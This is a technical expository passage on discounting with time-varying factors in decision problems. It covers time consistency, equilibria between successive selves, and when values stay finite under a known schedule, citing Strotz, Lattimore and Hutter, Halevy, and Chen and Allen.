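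So a factor that applies two steps later changes what the owner should do at date 1. It can do this even when it is slightly below one, because the price is also rising. Waiting from date 1 to date 3 multiplies the present value by 0.96 × 1.03 × γ₃ × 1.03, which is above one whenever γ₃ is above about 0.982. With a flat price, waiting would be better only if γ₂γ₃ were above one, so at least one of the two factors would have to exceed one.

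Looking two steps ahead would have solved this problem, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. If three factors of 0.96 came before the 1.01 instead of one, waiting from date 1 would still be better by about 0.6 percent, but the owner would have to look four steps ahead to see this.

Forest owners face a similar choice when they decide at what age to cut a stand of trees. Alvarez and Koskela (2001), in *Wicksellian Theory of Forest Rotation under Interest Rate Variability*, study a single harvest when the interest rate moves along a known path towards its long-run level. The best time to cut is when the growth rate of the timber's value has fallen to the current interest rate. This happens sooner if the interest rate is due to rise than if it stays at its current level, and later if it is due to fall.

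Suppose the value of a stand of timber is growing at 6 percent a year, and the growth rate falls by half a point each year. At a constant interest rate of 3 percent, the owner should cut after six years. If the interest rate starts at 3 percent and rises by a quarter of a point a year, the owner should cut after four years. If it instead falls by a quarter of a point a year, the owner should cut after twelve, when the growth rate and the interest rate are both zero. At a constant interest rate of −0.5 percent, the owner should wait thirteen years, when the timber is already losing value.

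Unlike the owner of the asset, who has to look ahead, the forest owner needs only the current rate to know when to cut, because Alvarez and Koskela's conditions ensure that growth drops below the interest rate once and stays there, much like the monotone condition. A temporary dip in rates after that point would make the rule fail, as the factor of 1.01 did for the asset.

### Changing the weights or changing the rewards

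Only the ratios between weights affect the choice of policy. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no choice, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting*, because it multiplies the value of every policy by that number. In an example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent on a grid must commit to one of six targets. The nearest gives an average reward of 20 at step 1, and the next gives 35 at step 3. The second is better if the weight on step 3 is more than 20/35, or 0.57, of the weight on step 1. With a constant factor of 0.8, the ratio is 0.64 and an agent that considers only average rewards chooses the second target, but with weights of 1/(1 + t), the ratio is 0.5 and the agent chooses the first.

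A schedule can also be exchanged for a change in rewards. Pick any constant factor γ and replace each reward r_t with

r̃_t = (Γ(0, t)/γ^t) r_t.

Discounting r̃_t by γ^t gives Γ(0, t) r_t, the same discounted reward as under the schedule, so every policy keeps its value and the best policy does not change. Carmon uses this step to move the discounting into the rewards.

With γ = 0.95, the multipliers Γ(0, t)/γ^t in the selling problem are 1, 1.032, 1.042 and 1.108 at dates 0 to 3, and they stay at 1.108 afterwards. The owner should therefore act like someone who has a constant factor of 0.95 and an asset priced at 100, 106.25, 110.59, 121.10 and 124.74 at dates 0 to 4. That person also does best by selling at date 3, for a present value of 0.857 × 121.10 = 103.83.

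With γ = 1, the multiplier is the cumulative factor. A one-step factor of 0.96 then has the same effect as rewards that shrink by 4 percent per step, and a factor of 1.01 has the same effect as rewards that grow by 1 percent per step. Lattimore and Hutter mention the view that discounting is therefore unnecessary, since the rewards themselves can express a preference for early or late consumption. They see an advantage in keeping it, because it gives the designer of an agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is. The equivalence also means that an observer can't tell from behaviour whether someone who waits has a factor of 1.01 and constant rewards or a factor of 1 and rewards that grow by 1 percent per step, because the choices are identical.

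A factor above one therefore favours postponing gains and bringing costs forward. Suppose the asset's owner also owes 100 and can pay at any date up to date 3. In today's units, paying at dates 0 to 3 costs 100, 98, 94.08 and 95.02, so it is best to pay at date 2. If the last factor were 0.97 instead of 1.01, paying at date 3 would cost 91.26 and would be best. If the owner could instead collect a fixed gain of 100 at either date 2 or date 3, it would be best to collect at date 3 under the factor of 1.01 and at date 2 under 0.97.

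A schedule cannot express every change in rewards, because it multiplies all the rewards at a given date by the same number. If a repair becomes twice as expensive next year while the machine earns as much as before, generally no schedule of factors reproduces the effect.

A schedule of factors can include the survival probabilities that the first section treated as discount factors. Ilhuicatzi-Roldán and colleagues prove that the controller can multiply each factor by the probability of surviving the next step, if the controller's actions do not affect when the process stops. Their factors never exceed one, but the multiplication works the same way for factors above one. If interest alone would give a factor of 1.01 and there is a 3 percent chance that the process ends before the next step, the combined factor is 1.01 × 0.97, or about 0.98.

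Chen and Allen extend another such equivalence, called reward shaping. The method assigns a number Φ_t(s) to each state s and date t, and adds γ_(t+1)Φ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s) to the reward when the process moves from s at date t to s′ at date t+1. Over a whole path, −Φ₀ of the starting state remains, while every other number is added once and subtracted once at the same weight. No action can affect the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same. The cancellation depends on using the right factor at each date, and a designer who used 0.95 throughout would leave a remainder at every step where the true factor differed.

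The last column of the selling table has this form. Let Φ_t be the price while the owner still holds the asset, and zero after the sale. Selling then earns nothing extra, and waiting earns the discounted change in price. The owner's problem is now to collect the entries +0.94, −1.13, +4.02 and −2.23 in order and stop when the running total is highest. The myopic owner stops at the first negative entry. Alvarez and Koskela rewrite the forest problem in the same way, as the value of cutting now plus the best total that waiting can add.

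### Putting things off for ever

Now suppose the discount factor is 1.01 at every step, and someone holds a prize of 100 that they can take once, at any date. Taking it at date n is worth 100 × 1.01^n. This value rises with every step, so there is no best date to take the prize, and a holder who always waits receives nothing.

A deadline at date T solves the problem, since the best choice is then to take the prize at T. As T increases, the best policy approaches never taking the prize, which is the worst policy. The monotone condition does not rule this out, because the one-step comparison never favours stopping and the condition therefore holds trivially.

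The same problem can arise when the values are finite. Suppose the weight on date t is 2 − 1/(t + 1), so the weights on dates 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.5, about 1.67 and 1.75. Every one-step factor is above one, though the factors approach one. The longer the holder waits, the closer the prize's value gets to 200, but it never reaches 200. The Bellman equation has a finite solution with V₀ = 200, in which waiting is the best action at every date, but a holder who always waits gets nothing. Chen and Allen's conditions exclude this case because the products of the factors do not shrink to zero.

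An undiscounted prize that keeps growing has the same effect, by the rescaling equivalence. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers an agent that receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first acts at step k. With a lifetime of m steps, the agent should wait until step m to act, but with an infinite lifetime it never acts and gets zero, although it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to one.

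In the other example, from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a worker can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, and values only holidays. With 110 days to live, the worker should work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With longer to live, the worker should work more days first. An immortal worker who applied the same reasoning would never take a holiday.

Lattimore and Hutter study a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2) that an agent can take at any date t. They show that for every constant discount factor below one, there is a best date to take it, so waiting forever is not optimal. That date is 3 when the factor is 0.95 and 30 when it is 0.999. For more general discount weights, they prove that an optimal policy exists if the expected discounted value of the remaining rewards shrinks to zero over time. This condition holds whenever rewards lie between zero and one and the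 weights have a finite sum.

Economists met the same difficulty in the theory of saving. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, considered a model economy whose planner discounts utility at a positive, zero or negative rate. Zero was the lowest rate for which a best path existed. Below zero, the planner can always do better by sacrificing early and delaying the reward a little longer.

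Discount factors above one do not lead the holder of a prize to postpone taking it forever, as long as the factors eventually fall below one and stay there. If the prize is 100 and the factor is 1.01 for fifty steps and 0.95 afterwards, the holder should take it at date 50, when it is worth about 164 in today's units.

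## When plans are kept: discounting by date, by delay and by age

Someone whose discount factor is 0.5 for the first step and 0.9 afterwards runs a worn machine today and repairs it tomorrow, as planned. Other kinds of variation in discounting can make people drop their plans even when nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz explained the difference with a glass of champagne. He might give extra weight to drinking it on 26 September because that is his birthday, and this weight stays the same as the day approaches. Or he might give it little weight because the day is far off, and then the weight will probably rise as the day gets closer.

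### Three rules for the weights

Let w_k(t) be the weight that a decision maker at date k gives to a reward at date t, with w_k(k) = 1. Papers on time-varying discounting use three rules for these weights.

Discounting by date is the known schedule of the earlier sections, so w_k(t) is the cumulative factor Γ(k, t).

Under discounting by delay, the weight depends only on how far in the future the reward is, so w_k(t) = h(t − k) for some function h. The best-known case is hyperbolic discounting, with h(n) = 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means more impatience.

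Under discounting by age, the decision maker at date k applies one constant factor, g(k), to the whole future, then replaces it with another constant factor, g(k+1), at the next date. Gan and colleagues study this case with people in mind who care more about the future as they grow older.

The table shows an example of each rule. The age-based decision maker has a factor of 1/2 today and 2/3 tomorrow.

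| Rule | Today's weights on dates 0, 1, 2, 3 | Tomorrow's weights on dates 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| By date | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 |
| By delay | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
| By age | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 2/3, 4/9 |

In this example, discounting by date and discounting by delay give the same weights today but different weights tomorrow. Under discounting by date, a reward at date 3 counts for 3/4 as much as one at date 2, both today and tomorrow. Under discounting by delay, that ratio falls from 3/4 today to 2/3 tomorrow, and under discounting by age it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone offered 10 at date 2 or 14 at date 3 prefers to wait only if the ratio is above 10/14, or about 0.71. The person who discounts by delay therefore plans today to wait for the 14, but tomorrow prefers the 10.

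### Which weights keep a plan

Weights are time-consistent if, in every decision problem, a plan that is best by today's weights is still best by the weights of each later date. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when each date's weights are proportional to the first date's. For every date k there must be a positive number α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k w_0(t) for every date t from k onward.

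One half of the proof shows that the original plan stays optimal if the weights are proportional. In that case, the decision maker at date k maximises the original sum over the remaining dates, multiplied by α_k. The rest of the original plan already maximises that sum, because otherwise changing it would have improved the whole plan at the start.

For the other half, take two future dates t₁ and t₂ and a choice between x at t₁ and y at t₂, with x and y set so that the decision maker at date 0 is indifferent, which means w_0(t₁)x = w_0(t₂)y. Suppose that at date k the decision maker strictly prefers x. If y is raised by a tiny amount, the best plan at date 0 is to take y, but at date k it is still to take x, so the plan fails. The same argument works, with x raised instead, if the later preference is for y. Consistency therefore requires indifference at date k too, so w_k(t₂)/w_k(t₁) equals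 w_0(t₂)/w_0(t₁). Since this holds for every pair of dates, the weights at date k must be proportional to those at date 0, with a single constant α_k.

Any known schedule of positive factors passes the test, because Γ(k, t) = Γ(0, t)/Γ(0, k), so α_k is 1/Γ(0, k). In the selling problem, with factors of 0.98, 0.96 and 1.01, the weights at date 0 on dates 1, 2 and 3 are 0.98, 0.941 and 0.950. At date 1 they are the same numbers divided by 0.98, or 1, 0.96 and 0.970. The owner who decides at date 0 to sell at date 3 still wants to do so at dates 1 and 2. Lattimore and Hutter keep all weights between zero and one, but the proof compares only ratios of weights, so it still holds when some factors are above one.

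Conversely, any time-consistent discounting with positive weights can be written as a known schedule, because γ_t = w_0(t)/w_0(t − 1) reproduces every later date's choices.

Strotz's 1955 result is the special case of discounting by delay, where the condition becomes h(t − k) = α_k h(t). With k = 1, h(t) must be the same multiple of h(t − 1) at every t, so the weights must be 1, γ, γ², …. Strotz reasons that if 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957, a person who divides consumption between them in 1956 will make the same division a year later. He calls this the "harmony case". The condition requires a constant factor but doesn't limit its size, so 1.01 satisfies it as well as 0.95 does.

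Gan and colleagues cite Strotz for the claim that only a constant discount factor is time-consistent. The claim is false unless weights depend on delay alone. Strotz's theorem restricts only the part of his model that depends on delay. He put the effect of the date into the utility of consumption, which can vary from date to date in any way.

Survival probabilities can produce hyperbolic weights without causing plans to change. Suppose a process is still running at date t with probability 1/(1 + t), so that the weights seen from date 0 are hyperbolic. If the process is still running at date k, the probability that it reaches date t becomes (1 + k)/(1 + t), which is the original weight multiplied by 1 + k. This factor is the same for every t, so the plan holds, although someone who saw only the choices at date 0 might expect it to fail.

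Government decisions can produce delay-based weights even when nobody is weak-willed. In a growth model from Ekeland and Lazrak's *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), a government adds up the remaining lifetime utilities of everyone alive and the full lifetime utilities of people not yet born. If its discount rate differs from the citizens', the weights are a mixture of two constant-factor schedules. For example, an equal mix of the factors 0.5 and 0.9 gives weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.53, so the one-step factor rises from 0.70 to 0.76. Each new government restarts the mixture from its own date and ignores the wishes of people who have died, so it drops its predecessor's plan.

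Chen and Allen use "time consistency" in another sense, to mean that the same policy stays optimal at every future date, which makes the policy stationary. The owner who runs a worn machine today and repairs it tomorrow is inconsistent in that sense but consistent in Strotz's. Every decision maker in Chen and Allen's framework is consistent in Strotz's sense, because the weights are products of one-step factors.

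### Which rule people follow

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences that economists had often conflated. Preferences are stationary if delaying two payments by the same amount of time never changes which one a person prefers today. They are time-invariant if a person who faces the same payments and delays at a later date makes the same choice. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated payments does not change as the dates approach.

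Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and someone today prefers 110 in five weeks to 100 in four weeks. Time invariance implies that four weeks from now they will prefer 110 five weeks away to 100 four weeks away. Stationarity then implies that they will also prefer 110 one week away to 100 immediately. This is the original choice, so they will keep their plan.

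When the factors vary, each rule has exactly one of these properties. Discounting by date is consistent, discounting by delay is time-invariant, and discounting by age is stationary at any one date. Economists who implicitly assume time invariance will treat consistency and stationarity as the same thing. *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that only consistency has any appeal as a requirement of rationality. For example, someone who wants wine on day 10 in particular does not have stationary preferences, but their later self agrees with them about day 10.

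Halevy measured the three properties in economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between $100 and a slightly different amount a week later, first with the $100 due at once and then with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later, the students made the second choice again, with the $100 now due at once. The main experiment had 117 usable subjects. A repeat had 59, and in it the gap was five weeks and the students did not know in advance that they would choose again.

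| Properties that the choices satisfied | Matching rule | Main experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Constant factor | 35% | 37% |
| Only time consistency | By date | 13% | 5% |
| Only time invariance | By delay | 10% | 10% |
| Only stationarity | By age | 21% | 20% |
| None | – | 21% | 27% |

About half of the students were consistent in the main experiment, and the pure delay pattern, which theories of hyperbolic discounting assume, was rare. The "by age" label needs caution because people barely age in four weeks. Halevy suspects that a shortage of cash explains the pattern. Of the 25 students in the main experiment who took the immediate $100 on every line of one of the lists, only four made time-invariant choices. The average student wanted about $103.70 instead of $100 to wait one week. That implies a weekly discount factor of 0.96, which would make a payment a year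 away worth about 15 percent of its value. Few people can discount money that steeply in general, so the choices probably reflected short-term needs and trust in the experimenter as well as discounting.

Three students in the main experiment chose the later payment on every line, including lines where it was smaller, so their weekly discount factor was above one. Halevy left them out of the analysis.

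### Two plans that fail

In Gan and colleagues' example, an agent can take a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so the 100 is worth 0.95³ × 100 = 85.7 and the 110 is worth 0.95⁴ × 110 = 89.6, and the agent plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its discount factor drops to 0.75. The rewards are now two and three steps away, worth 0.75² × 100 = 56.3 and 0.75³ × 110 = 46.4, so the agent switches to the 100.

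The same numbers cause no conflict if they describe a dated schedule, with a factor of 0.95 for the first step and 0.75 for every later one. At step 0, the 100 is worth 0.95 × 0.75² × 100 = 53.4 and the 110 is worth 44.1, so the agent plans from the start to take the 100. The best choice therefore depends on both the factors and whether 0.95 applies to one step or to the entire future as seen from step 0.

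A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse as rewards get closer, even though the discount function stays the same. Lattimore and Hutter mention the common finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. With weights of 1/(1 + 0.2n) for a delay of n days, a person prefers to wait for the $110 when the $100 is more than five days away, and prefers the $100 when it is closer.

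Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives equal weight to rewards now and one step away, and no weight to anything later. They offer it the growing reward from the last section, worth (t + 1)/(t + 2) at date t. At date 0 the agent prefers 2/3 at date 1 to 1/2 now, so it waits. At date 1 it prefers 3/4 at date 2 to 2/3 now, so it waits again. Because the reward keeps growing, the agent postpones forever and earns nothing.

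Here the agent always has a best plan, to take the reward at the next date, but never carries it out. By contrast, the prize whose value rises forever under a factor of 1.01 has no best date. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of weights, but Lattimore and Hutter think that serious trouble is rare in practice because few strategic games reward postponement. An agent that gives equal weight to all rewards up to a fixed final date, however far off, has consistent weights and takes the reward on the last day.

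Lattimore and Hutter prove that small departures from consistency do little harm when rewards lie between zero and one. They measure the gap between two sets of weights by adding up the absolute differences over all later dates. The loss from later changes of mind, judged from the first date, is at most the sum of the gaps between successive sets of weights, plus one more gap and a small remainder. All the weights must be in the units of one date, or even a constant factor would seem to change. Rounding errors in a constant factor therefore cannot cause large losses, and neither can ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant cut-off. The bound is useless for the agent that looks one step beyond the present, because its gap is 1 at every date.

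### A game between successive selves

Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". Later economists took this literally and modelled the decision as a game with one player per date. Each player chooses only that date's action and judges the results by that date's discount weights.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the first player can take a reward of 4 at date 1, which ends the game, or take 1 and let the second player choose between 3 at date 2 and 1 at date 2 followed by 3 at date 3. The first player's weights on dates 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 2, so the discount factor from date 2 to date 3 is 2. The second player's weights on dates 2 and 3 are 3 and 1.

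The first player would most like to pass and have the second player choose the pair, which is worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 to the first player. But the second player values the 3 at 3 × 3 = 9 and the pair at 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, and so takes the 3. Passing is therefore worth only 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 to the first player. Taking the 4 immediately is worth 2 × 4 = 8, so a first player who foresees the second player's choice takes the 4.

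This reasoning finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no player can gain by changing only their own action, whatever has happened before. If the game has a last date, backward induction finds such an equilibrium, with each player applying their own weights to the whole future.

A game that never ends has no last player to start from, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the value of distant rewards shrinks to zero. They set all rewards after some date to zero, find an equilibrium of the resulting finite game, and then make the date ever later. Some subsequence of these equilibria converges, meaning that its members agree on the actions for more and more of the early dates. The limit is an equilibrium of the original game because rewards far enough away hardly affect anyone's choice.

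An equilibrium need not be unique. The agent that keeps postponing has exactly two, and in both the players alternate between taking the reward and waiting. In one, the player at date 0 takes 1/2 because the next player would wait. In the other, the player at date 0 waits because the next player will take 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the player at date 0 can choose the better equilibrium by moving first. But the player at date 1 could reason in the same way and wait for the player at date 2 to take 3/4, and then the postponement starts again. The agent avoids this only if later players accept the equilibrium already chosen. The difficulty is greater in Ekeland and Lazrak's growth model, where the economy's capital can settle at any level in a whole interval, depending on what governments expect of their successors.

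Randomising never helps with a constant factor or a dated schedule, but with delay-based weights it may be the only way to get a stationary equilibrium. Suppose someone holds a prize of 100 that they can take once, and gives a weight of 1 to rewards now, 1.5 to rewards one step away, and nothing to later ones. If all future selves would take the prize at once, today's self should wait, because 150 is more than 100. If they would all wait, today's self should take it. So neither always taking nor always waiting is an equilibrium. But if each self takes the prize with probability 2/3, waiting is worth 1.5 × 2/3 × 100 = 100, the same as taking it, so no self can gain by changing its choice. Someone who ignored the conflict between selves would keep planning to take the prize at the next step and never take it. Strotz foresaw this case in a footnote, where he says that weights that rise with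 delay lead to "miserliness", saving for an expense that never comes.

In *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove that a randomised stationary equilibrium exists for general delay-based weights when there are finitely many states and the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough with the action. They add a bonus for randomness to the objective, show that the modified problem has an equilibrium, and let the bonus shrink to zero. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) extend the result to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards.

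Cao and Wang also study policy iteration, which here means repeatedly replacing a policy with the best response to it. Without the bonus, the method can alternate forever in the prize example, because the best response to always taking the prize is always waiting, and the best response to always waiting is always taking it. They prove that with the bonus the method converges quickly if discounting is strong enough. In a two-state example with weak discounting, it can alternate between two policies forever, even though the equilibrium is unique.

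### Finding an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter's proof does not provide a way to compute an equilibrium. Gan and colleagues give a method for discounting by age that works if the constant factors g(0), g(1), g(2), … approach a limit that is not a degenerate point. They call a factor degenerate if two policies tie for best there but differ in value at other factors. For the machine, the only degenerate point is ½, where running a worn machine and repairing it are equally good.

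A decision problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many degenerate points, because the difference between two policies' values is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor, which is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. If the limit is not a degenerate point, all the factors from some date T on lie in an interval that contains none. The best stationary policies are the same throughout that interval, so every player from T on can use one of them. Backward induction then gives the actions for dates T − 1 down to 0. Each of these earlier players must evaluate the whole path up to T with their own factor, so the work grows with the square of T, rather than in proportion to T as it does for a dated schedule.

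The first action in an equilibrium can be one that would not be optimal under any of the problem's discount factors held constant. In another example by Gan and colleagues, the first player's factor is 0.1 and all later players' is 0.8. With 0.1 throughout, the best action is to stay in the starting state, and with 0.8 throughout it is to move to a second state. In the equilibrium, the first player moves to a third state, earning 4 immediately and 3 at every later step. Staying is less attractive because the next player would leave and earn nothing on the way.

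Computing an equilibrium can take a very long time. Gan and colleagues show that deciding whether any equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of its input. No method can therefore always solve it in polynomial time. This holds even when the discount factor is constant up to date T and zero afterwards, because T can be huge while its description is short. A date of one million takes only twenty binary digits to write, but backward induction has to work through a million dates.

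Gan and colleagues prove hardness by translating an ordinary problem with one constant factor and a distant last day into the game. The ordinary problem was already known to be as hard, so this difficulty does not come from the conflict between selves. The computation is manageable if T is small or if the factors quickly settle away from the degenerate points.

An approximate equilibrium avoids the degenerate points. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing their own action. Gan and colleagues prove that one exists whenever the factors converge, and that every player after some date can use the same policy. To compute it, they find a date after which the factors stay within a very narrow band, treat the factor as constant from then on, and work backward. The approximation is accurate enough because a small change in the factor makes only a small change in the value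 of a stationary policy, as long as the factor is bounded away from one. The running time depends on how long the factors take to settle, so the computation is still long when T is distant.

### What each response costs

Strotz describes three responses to the conflict. A person can bind their later selves, ignore the problem, or choose the best plan that those selves will follow, which is roughly an equilibrium. The table compares the three responses in four of the examples, using the first self's weights.

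| Example | Bind later selves | Ignore the conflict | Play an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Reward that grows from 1/2 towards 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 or 2/3 |
| Three-date game | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Prize of 100 with weights 1, 1.5, 0 | 150 | 0 | 100, if randomised |

If binding is free, it is always best for the first self. The most that self should give up for it is the difference between the value of the binding plan and the equilibrium value. In the three-date game this difference is 1, which equals half a unit of reward at date 1. Strotz saw people paying to bind themselves when they chose savings plans with poor returns, and he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought that people bind themselves less often than they might because they are unsure of their future tastes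 and opportunities, and so value keeping their options open.

Later selves also lose something. In the first example, a self at step 1 who has to wait for the 110 has something worth 46.4 instead of 56.3, so the first column is the best outcome only when judged from the first date. Strotz saw no neutral way to choose between the selves, but he trusted people's judgement about periods that did not start soon. He would let someone decide today how much to save for the rest of their life, with the plan starting in a couple of years.

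An agent that ignored the conflict lost little in the first example and everything in the second and fourth, where it could postpone at every date. The equilibrium avoids these losses, but each self must know the weights of all later selves, and all the selves must expect the same equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that anyone who can choose an agent's weights should choose time-consistent ones, for which the three responses give the same value.

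## When values stay finite under a known schedule

Someone who discounts by date sticks to their plans, but if every plan has infinite value, they have no basis for choosing among them. With a constant discount factor, values are finite if the factor is below one. When the factor varies over time, keeping every factor below one is neither sufficient nor necessary for finite values. Rewards are at most R in absolute value unless stated otherwise.

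### Factors below one are neither enough nor necessary

Let the factors be γ_t = 1 − 1/(t + 1)² for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first three are 0.75, 0.889 and 0.9375, and all of them are below one. Each factor equals t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², so most terms in their product cancel and leave

Γ(0, n) = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)).

The cumulative factor falls from 0.75 to 0.667 to 0.625 and approaches ½ without reaching it. A reward of 1 at any date therefore adds more than ½ to today's value, so a reward of 1 at every date has infinite value.

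Values may not stay finite even if the product of the discount factors shrinks to zero. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), with one-step factors of t/(t + 1), shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite. The sum grows very slowly, reaching about 7.5 after the first thousand weights and about 14.4 after the first million. Lattimore and Hutter identify hyperbolic weights as the only frequently used ones with an infinite sum.

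If the factors alternate between 1.02 and 0.95, two successive steps multiply the weight on a reward by 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969, so the weights shrink by 3.1 percent every two steps even though half the factors are above one. The remaining weight S_t, the sum of the weights on all dates from t on, depends on which factor comes next. If it is 1.02, then S_t = 1 + 1.02 + 0.969S_t, which gives 65.2. If it is 0.95, then S_t = 1 + 0.95 + 0.969S_t, which gives 62.9. A constant factor of √0.969, about 0.984, would give 64.0. Values are therefore finite and at most 65.2R. Sargent and Stachurski make the same point about real interest rates and call it too strict to require every factor to be below one.

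### Three conditions of increasing strength

The weakest useful condition is that S₀, the sum of the cumulative factors from date 0, is finite. No policy is then worth more than S₀R at date 0.

A stronger condition than finite S₀ is that S_t is finite at every date t. The two are equivalent if all the factors are positive, because S₀ is the sum of the weights before date t plus Γ(0, t)S_t. They can differ if some factor is zero. For example, if γ₁ = 0 and every later factor is 1, then S₀ = 1 but S₁ is infinite. In this example, rewards after date 0 don't affect the value at date 0, but the Bellman equation at that date multiplies zero by infinity.

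The strongest condition is that one number B bounds S_t at every date, so that no value exceeds BR. This is stronger than requiring each S_t to be finite, as cumulative factors of 1/(t + 1)² show. Their one-step factors are 0.25, 0.444, 0.5625 and so on, rising towards one. The weights from date 0 add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. At a later date t, S_t is the sum of the remaining weights divided by the weight at t. It is 10.5 at date 9, 100.5 at date 99 and about t + 1.5 in general. A reward of 1 at every date therefore has a finite value at each date, but that value grows without limit.

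Hutter calls the remaining weight, relative to the current step's weight, the "quasi-horizon". He considers an almost identical schedule, with weight 1/(k(k + 1)) on step k, whose quasi-horizon at that step is exactly k + 1. An agent with these weights becomes more farsighted in proportion to its age, without ever changing its plans. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and suggests that people of age k rarely plan more than about the next k years. As the horizon lengthens, the agent increasingly values the long-run average. Hutter proves that on such a schedule, if the average reward has a limit, the value divided by the remaining weight approaches the same limit.

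The average logarithm of the factors gives a quick test of the weakest condition. Let

a_t = (ln γ₁ + ln γ₂ + … + ln γ_t)/t,

so that Γ(0, t) = e^(t·a_t). If a_t eventually stays below some negative number, the cumulative factors shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence and their sum is finite. If a_t keeps returning above some positive number, the cumulative factors keep returning above one and the sum is infinite. This is the root test from calculus. It also has a financial meaning, because Γ(0, t) = 1/(1 + s_t)^t, where s_t is the spot rate for date t, and so a_t = −ln(1 + s_t). Values are finite if spot rates for distant dates stay above some positive number, even if many of the forward rates are negative.

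The root test is inconclusive if a_t approaches zero. This happens both for the weights 1/(t + 1)², which have a finite sum, and for 1/(t + 1), which do not. Passing the test also does not guarantee a common bound on the remaining weight at all dates. *On exponential stability for linear discrete-time systems in Banach spaces* (Popa, Ceauşu and Megan, 2013) gives an example in which the factor is c·e^(t+1) at odd dates and c·e^(−t) at even dates, for a constant c below 1/e. With c = 0.3, the first four factors are 2.2, 0.04, 16.4 and 0.005. Each large factor and the small one after it together multiply a reward by 0.09. The remaining weight still grows from 7.7 at date 0 to 50 at date 2 and 362 at date 4, because the factor that follows each even date keeps getting larger.

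| One-step factors | Long-run average logarithm | Remaining weight at date 0 | Common bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.051 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.02 and 0.95 in turn | −0.016 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Popa and colleagues' factors, c = 0.3 | −0.2 at odd dates, −1.2 at even dates | 7.7 | None |
| (t/(t + 1))² | 0 | 1.64 | None |
| t/(t + 1) | 0 | Infinite | None |
| 1 − 1/(t + 1)² | 0 | Infinite | None |

The common bound also helps identify the true values among the solutions to the Bellman equations. With positive factors, adding k/Γ(0, t) to the value of every state at date t gives another solution for any constant k, because γ_(t+1) × k/Γ(0, t+1) = k/Γ(0, t). If there is a common bound, these false solutions grow without limit, so the true values are the only bounded solution. Otherwise, the true values may also grow without limit. For example, with weights of 1/(t + 1)², the true values can grow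 like t, while the false solutions grow like t². In that case, the true values are the only solution for which Γ(0, t)V_t shrinks to zero.

### Chen and Allen's four assumptions

Chen and Allen let the discount factor depend on the transition as well as the date, so γ_(t+1)(s, a, s′) applies when action a moves the process from state s at date t to state s′. Their theory requires four assumptions.

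| Assumption | What it is for |
|---|---|
| No factor is negative. | A better future never makes today's value lower, so it is always right to plan on the best continuation. |
| Rewards are bounded by a constant R at all dates. | No single reward can make a value infinite. |
| On every trajectory and from every date, the cumulative factors add up to at most B. | Together with bounded rewards, this keeps every value between −BR and BR. |
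| The largest factor available at each date, multiplied over successive dates, gives a product that shrinks to zero. | The value left over at a distant date no longer affects today's value. |

The third assumption applies the common bound to each trajectory. It excludes the weights 1/(t + 1)², although Lattimore and Hutter's theorem still guarantees an optimal policy at date 0 for them.

Chen and Allen use the fourth assumption when they apply the recursion V_t = r_t + γ_(t+1)V_(t+1) repeatedly. After m steps, V_t equals the sum of m discounted rewards plus a remainder, which is V at the last date multiplied by the cumulative discount factor. The assumption makes this remainder go to zero as m grows, leaving the infinite sum. Chen and Allen also use the assumption to prove that two policies that agree from date n on have the same values from then on.

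### A common bound forces geometric decay

If the factors depend only on the date, the fourth assumption follows from the third. The proof starts from the recursion S_t = 1 + γ_(t+1)S_(t+1). Subtracting 1 and dividing by S_t gives

γ_(t+1)S_(t+1)/S_t = 1 − 1/S_t ≤ 1 − 1/B.

The left side is the share of the weight remaining at date t that lies on later dates. Today always holds at least 1/B of the remaining weight, so each step uses up at least that share. Multiplying these inequalities for the dates t to m − 1 cancels every S except the first and the last:

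Γ(t, m)S_m/S_t ≤ (1 − 1/B)^(m−t).

Since S_m is at least 1 and S_t is at most B, it follows that

Γ(t, m) ≤ B(1 − 1/B)^(m−t).

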